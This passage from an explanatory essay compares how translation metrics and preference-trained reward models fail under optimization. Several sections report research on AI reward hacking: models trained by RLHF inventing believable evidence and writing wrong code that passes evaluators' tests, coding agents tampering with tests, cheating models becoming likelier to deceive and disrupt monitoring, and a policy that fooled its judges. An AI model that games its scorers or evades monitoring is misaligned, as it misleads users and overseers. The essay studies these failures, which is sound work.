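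Changing the rating format can also change which system looks best. In the official WMT25 ratings from English to Japanese, the human translation scored 89.2 and Gemini scored 85.8. When Zouhar and colleagues had translators rate a sample of the same material with contrastive ESA, three translations at a time, Gemini scored 83.2 and the human translation 81.3. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that different formats ranked systems inconsistently. A drop in a metric's agreement with people from one year to the next may therefore be due to the ratings as much as the metric.

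Some developers have begun to replace human labels for this reason. Cohere's team found that training its translation error detector on human labels alone barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the annotators were inconsistent, so it used labels from a strong language model instead. Tencent's researchers compared their own judge, TransRubric, with 10 professional annotators. TransRubric's repeated scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across the annotators. It also picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. That advantage is modest, and consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

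Human ratings also take a lot of time. WMT25 collected about 106,000 ratings for the 14 directions that used ESA, which amounts to about 2,100 hours of work based on the average time per segment in each direction. Contrastive ESA could reduce this time. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, showing three translations at a time cut the average from 78 to 54 seconds per segment.

Another way to save money is to combine a few human ratings with many metric scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the quality difference between two systems as

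$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times \text{metric gap}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\text{human gap}_{\text{rated}} - \lambda \times \text{metric gap}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

Each gap is the first system's average score minus the second's, and λ sets how much the metric counts. Suppose the first system was trained on the metric, which puts it 6 points ahead on thousands of unrated segments. On a small rated sample, the metric puts it 5 points ahead, but people put it only 1 point ahead. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 + (1 − 5), or 2 points. The rated sample shows that the metric exaggerates the lead by about 4 points, so the formula subtracts those 4 points from the metric's 6-point lead.

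The share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences, given the best λ and many more unrated than rated segments. A correlation of 0.6 would save 36%. The method needs new ratings for each comparison, because a system that has exploited the metric more will have a larger error to subtract. It also leaves the metric unchanged, so further training on it would still reward the same errors.

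## How do translation metrics differ from preference-trained reward models?

Translation metrics and reward models can both fail under optimization, but they differ in their training data, tasks and uses. Because of some of these differences, optimization can go further or does less damage in translation than in RLHF, while other differences have the opposite effect.

### Ratings have a zero point and comparisons don't

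Most translation metrics learn from ratings of single translations, on a scale where 0 means that no meaning survived. Most reward models learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding one number to all the rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and neither does adding a different number for each prompt. Let *C*(*x*) be any function of the prompt, and replace every reward *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*) + *C*(*x*). The difference between two answers is then

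$$\bigl(r(x,y_1) + C(x)\bigr) - \bigl(r(x,y_2) + C(x)\bigr) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the training loss. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question 7 and 6. A second model that scores both pairs 2 and 1 fits the comparisons equally well, so we can't conclude from the first model's scores that the legal answer with a 7 is better than the cooking answer with a 2.

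For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends testing a reward model's accuracy on new pairs, its calibration, and the behavior of models trained with it. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. For example, among the pairs where it predicts a 73% preference for the first answer, people choose that answer about 73% of the time.

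The missing zero point doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares answers to a single prompt. It also doesn't change which model is best under a KL penalty, because *C*(*x*) multiplies every output's weight by the same factor. It does matter when developers want to know whether an answer is already good enough.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show what can happen without such a threshold. Suppose people would prefer answer A to a decent answer 99% of the time, and answer B to the same decent answer 99.9% of the time. Most people would see little difference between A and B, but the two answers' rewards differ by 2.3, so training with β = 1 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by ten. The reward model probably can't reliably tell such good answers apart.

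Their solution is to subtract *t*(*x*), the reward of an answer that is good enough, and use the logarithm of the resulting preference probability:

$$u(x,y) = \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - t(x))}}$$

The subtraction removes *C*(*x*), and the new reward can't rise above zero. B becomes only 1.01 times as likely relative to A. To set *t*(*x*) for helpfulness, the team sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and took the 85th percentile of their rewards. When they trained models to be both helpful and harmless, the new rewards gave better results than the raw ones at every level of KL divergence, as judged by other models. With the raw rewards, quality fell at high KL divergence.

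A translation metric's scale also drifts, even though rating scales have a top and a bottom, which should make the problem milder than in preference-trained reward models. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET, like CometKiwi, gave empty translations positive scores, averaging 0.34 from English to German and 0.39 from English to Chinese. Within a single language pair, the score also depended on the source sentence.

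The scale also depends on which systems people rated. Average human ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, so a metric can learn the usual score for a language pair in addition to the quality of a translation. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German training data, COMET's average score for the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A metric's scores are easier to interpret than rewards, but a score of 0.80 can still indicate different levels of quality for different language pairs.

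Reward models can also be trained on ratings, and translation metrics on preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared reward models trained on each kind of data. The ratings model scored 93.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, almost the same as the preference model's 92.7. Starting the preference training from the ratings model raised the score to 93.7. In translation, ReMedy learns from pairs of translations, and *PEAR* outputs only the difference in quality between two translations.

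People could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this because such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. These comparisons would also set the prompts' zero points relative to each other, since *C*(*x*) would no longer cancel.

### What the scorer sees and learns from

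A reference translation gives the metric a good human answer to compare with, which a reward model usually lacks. But correct translations can differ from the reference, and Gain and colleagues point out that a human translator sometimes has to decide something the source leaves open. For example, someone translating "my cousin" into German has to choose between *Cousin* (male) and *Cousine* (female), and a metric may then penalize a system that chose the other word.

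References didn't prevent every collapse either. BLEURT had a reference for each sentence and still rewarded the repeated hotel text. COMET can also give high scores to translations in the wrong language. For English to Ukrainian, Zouhar and colleagues found that it gave a real system's Ukrainian translations 0.832 and the same system's Russian translations 0.807, although the references were in Ukrainian. Chinese translations scored 0.540, still higher than unrelated Ukrainian sentences (0.472). A small gain elsewhere could easily offset the 0.025 lost by writing in Russian.

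A reference therefore makes overoptimization somewhat milder in translation, but only when there is one. Many teams train with QE metrics so that they can use source texts nobody has translated. Some RLHF tasks, meanwhile, have a known correct answer. Gehrmann reports that language model judges, like translation metrics, tend to do better when they have a correct answer to compare with.

The small size of translation metrics has tended to make them easier to exploit. CometKiwi is much smaller than the language models now trained to translate, which often have 7 billion parameters or more. RLHF experiments often use reward models about as large as the policy or larger, and Gao and colleagues found that larger ones were harder to exploit. But the sizes vary in both fields, since Wang and colleagues used reward models of only 220 million parameters, while MetricX-25 has 12 billion. A small metric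 may also be good at its one task, as CometKiwi's results against GPT-4o from English to Chinese suggest. Translation researchers don't seem to have repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with metrics of different sizes, so it isn't clear how much easier a small encoder is to exploit.

The training data differ too. A metric learns from translations that many teams submitted to WMT over the years. PEAR, for example, used ratings from 2016 to 2023, and one version added error annotations by GPT-4.1-mini. These data cover many kinds of mistakes, but perhaps not the ones a new system will make. WMT submissions are mostly valid translations, so few are empty or in the wrong language.

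In standard RLHF, people compare answers from the policy or closely related models, so the reward model has at least been trained on answers like those the policy writes at the start of RL training. This gives RLHF an advantage over translation metrics, though many developers don't follow the standard practice. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained reward models on answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, then used them to train a different model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

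### A source text to check against

A translation has to mean what its source means. Freitag and colleagues point out that the set of correct translations of a sentence is large and usually unknown. It is still much smaller than the set of good answers to "Write a story about a lighthouse." Overoptimization is milder in translation because a system has little left to gain once it has found a correct translation, and because a bilingual reader can usually say what is wrong with an incorrect one.

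However, someone who reads only the translation may not notice an error. *ELR-1000* (2025), a study of endangered Indic languages, found that nearly all the language models it tested scored higher for fluent English than for accuracy. In one example, Gemini's translation is natural English but turns a speaker's curry of star fruit and fish into a dish of bamboo shoot and fish. Metric optimization probably didn't cause this error, but a metric that handles the source language as poorly as Gemini does could reward it.

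Translation also has simple tests for gross failures. Zouhar and colleagues recommend scoring empty translations and those in the wrong language as zero, and using BLEU or chrF to catch other malformed output. Language and length checks fixed most of the collapsed systems in the 2024 experiments with best-of-8 training. Open-ended answers have no equally general test, because a very long answer may be what the user wanted.

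Programming comes closest, since a developer can test the code by running it, but a model can learn to exploit those tests too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that coding agents often write code that works only for the test cases, or tamper with the tests. A language detector gives a translation system much less to exploit.

### Trained raters and lay preferences

Professional translators notice more than crowd workers do. Freitag and colleagues had both groups rate the same ten English-to-German entries on a scale from 0 to 6. The crowd workers' averages were all between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professional error annotations better than the crowd workers did.

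Marking errors doesn't always require MQM specialists. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues tested ESA on 12 translation systems and one human translation, and found it faster and cheaper than MQM at the same quality.

Preference data for chatbots often come from anonymous users who spend a minute or so on each choice. Gehrmann notes that raters' culture and experience can change their judgments drastically, and averaging these judgments may not produce an answer that suits anyone. Translators disagree too, but they can check a translation against the source text. Translation therefore also has an advantage in its human data, although much of the data that metrics learn from is still direct assessment by non-experts.

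Metrics have also begun to influence the human ratings. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), a QE system marked likely errors before the raters started. The raters ended up with three times as many marked errors as in ordinary ESA and gave lower scores, perhaps because the marks drew their attention to faults. They didn't accept more of the suggestions over time, which suggests that they weren't learning to trust the QE system blindly. But if a translation system had trained on the same QE metric, it might have learned to avoid the errors that the metric marks, and raters would then see fewer errors marked in its output.

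### When wrong answers become more convincing

A flawed reward model does less harm if people can recognize the bad outputs it scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes these outputs harder to recognize.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The team trained it with PPO, using either a reward model built for this task or one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

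They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. In the table, approval is the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct. The last column shows how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

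| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. When answering questions, the trained model made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. When programming, it wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, their accuracy improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

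The setup may have exaggerated the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question task received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also truncated the passages so much that the policy lacked the information it needed for 86–88% of the questions, and it truncated about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team replied that the limited information was intentional, because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either.

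Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, unlike in the original setup. The missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but the choice of model and other settings mattered too. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

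Wen and colleagues showed that people accepted more wrong answers from the model after RLHF, even with the passage in front of them. This is good evidence that training against a scorer that lacks the information to check the facts can produce arguments that fool hurried readers. It is weaker evidence about how often RLHF does this when the scorer has that information.

A translation metric that ignored the source would be in the same position as those reward models. In Kovacs and colleagues' work, MetricX came close to this when it selected fluent but inaccurate translations of Chinese user reviews. But professional raters could read the Chinese, so they noticed the errors.

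Ordinary users often can't tell when a translation is wrong. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors saw Spanish messages with English translations and had to pick the picture that matched each message. In one message, the writer described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, so the correct picture showed a decorated floor. The faulty translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fitted a picture of handwritten sticky notes.

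Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes in meaning, and those with none didn't reliably notice either problem. People with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Many who relied on a bad translation had no way to check it, though they didn't assume it was correct.

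*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat) uses "believability" to mean how likely a translation seems to match its source when the reader can't understand the source. Believable but wrong translations are the closest equivalent to Wen and colleagues' convincing wrong answers. However, the museum researchers built the errors into their materials, so their study doesn't show whether metric optimization makes errors more believable. Testing that would require showing monolingual readers a system's wrong translations from before and after training, and no such study seems to exist. For now, the problem looks milder in translation for researchers, who can hire bilingual raters, but not for users who need a translation because they can't read the source.

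### Training and grading with the same scorer

Translation metrics differ from reward models in how they are used. Researchers often improve and grade a translation system with the same metric, which causes the interference that Pombal and colleagues measured. Chatbots are less prone to this problem because a company's reward model is usually private, and outsiders evaluate the finished chatbot in other ways.

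RLHF doesn't completely separate training from evaluation either. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use Chatbot Arena votes to train, evaluate and advertise their models. A chatbot that has learned to please these voters will do well on the leaderboard even if its answers haven't improved.

### What a model learns from cheating

A system that exploits a translation metric produces bad translations, but a general-purpose language model that exploits its reward may change in other ways too. Rogero's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex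 tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, though it didn't fully solve the problem.

Recent models also seem to cheat more knowingly. Rogero's *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits by trial and error, with models that reason about how a task will be evaluated. It cites a benchmark in which 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. In another test, a model cheated 80% of the time, and telling it "Please do not cheat" made no difference.

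Rogero also describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting beliefs about what its users wanted and what its automatic grader would reward. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose what the grader would reward. There is no similar evidence that a translation system knows anything about the metric it trains on. The small Qwen model that wrote each translation twice could have found this exploit by chance and kept using it because the repeated translations scored higher.

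These findings don't show that exploiting a reward model always leads to wider misbehavior. Most of the deliberate cheating that Rogero describes involved programming tests and benchmarks rather than models of human preferences. Cheating also doesn't always spread, even between similar tasks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, cheating spread to new problems much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

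Some chatbot failures also closely resemble those in translation. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Later training on those answers reinforced the habit. The goblins, like the hotel reviews, spread because a learned scorer happened to rate them highly, and this didn't require the model to understand how it was being evaluated.

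So far, overoptimization seems milder in translation than in RLHF. A dedicated system such as NLLB can only translate, so any flaws it learns from a metric affect only its translations. This may not be true of the general-purpose language models that researchers now train to translate, but nobody seems to have tested whether training one to exploit a translation metric changes how it behaves in other tasks.

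### How language model judges narrow the gap

Developers in both fields now use language models as judges to evaluate outputs and supply training rewards. In RLHF, many developers have supplemented general preferences with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria. Gehrmann reports that Google used rubrics and learned reward models to train Gemini 2.5. MQM was already much like a rubric, with its error categories and fixed weights.

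MetaMetrics, which combines several existing metrics, scored highly on both WMT's metrics task for translation and the RewardBench benchmark for reward models, though with a different trained version for each.

The table gives a rough judgment of each difference, first between a COMET-style metric and a standard reward model, then between language model judges in the two fields.

| Feature of translation | Compared with RLHF | With language model judges |
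|---|---|---|
| Ratings instead of comparisons | Slightly milder | Mostly disappears, since a judge can give either |
| Reference translation | Milder, if there is one | Remains, but many judges work without one |
| Smaller scorer | Harsher | Mostly disappears |
| Ratings of past systems' outputs | Harsher | Shrinks, since a judge may need no ratings |
| Source text that fixes the meaning | Milder | Remains |
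| Cheap checks for gross failures | Milder | Remains |
| Trained raters | Milder | Shrinks as judges replace people |
| Same scorer for training and grading | Harsher | Can affect both fields |
| Fewer known effects on other behavior | Milder | Uncertain for general-purpose models |

Language model judges remove several of translation's disadvantages, but they can bring errors from one field into the other. When Gehrmann had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge summaries, the two models agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. The models may therefore be relying on the same features of the text, including misleading ones.

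A judge that follows written arguments could also be swayed by them. In the 2026 experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policy that fooled the judges added text praising its own refusals. COMET has no instructions for a translation to contradict, but a judge that reads the translation as part of its prompt might respond to similar tricks.

### Does the comparison mislead?

The best argument against comparing translation metrics with preference-trained reward models is that the best-known failures in translation are easy to spot, while those in RLHF may not be. Anyone can see that a hotel review isn't a translation of "123", and a simple program can detect the wrong language. A researcher who expected RLHF to fail in the same way would look for gibberish, add a few checks and could miss less obvious failures.

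The most worrying failures in RLHF are bad answers that convince the people checking them, perhaps from a model that has learned what its evaluators look for. Translation experiments provide almost no evidence about such a model. Translation researchers can also hire someone who reads both languages to check a translation, but there may be no one who can reliably check a model's answer to a hard research question.

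These objections are right about deliberate deception, but much of overoptimization doesn't depend on what the model understands. Choosing outputs for their high scores also selects for the scorer's errors, whether the choice comes from best-of-n, a training algorithm or a model that is planning to cheat. Translation failures aren't always obvious either. Two strong metrics missed the mistranslation about the seller's stock that Kovacs and colleagues reported, and raters in the experiments by Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes found a decline in quality even though the output hadn't turned into nonsense.

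The comparison is therefore stronger for some results than for others. A total collapse under a small encoder may have little bearing on a chatbot trained with a large reward model. The subtle losses that professional raters found are more relevant, because they occurred even though raters can check a translation against its source text.
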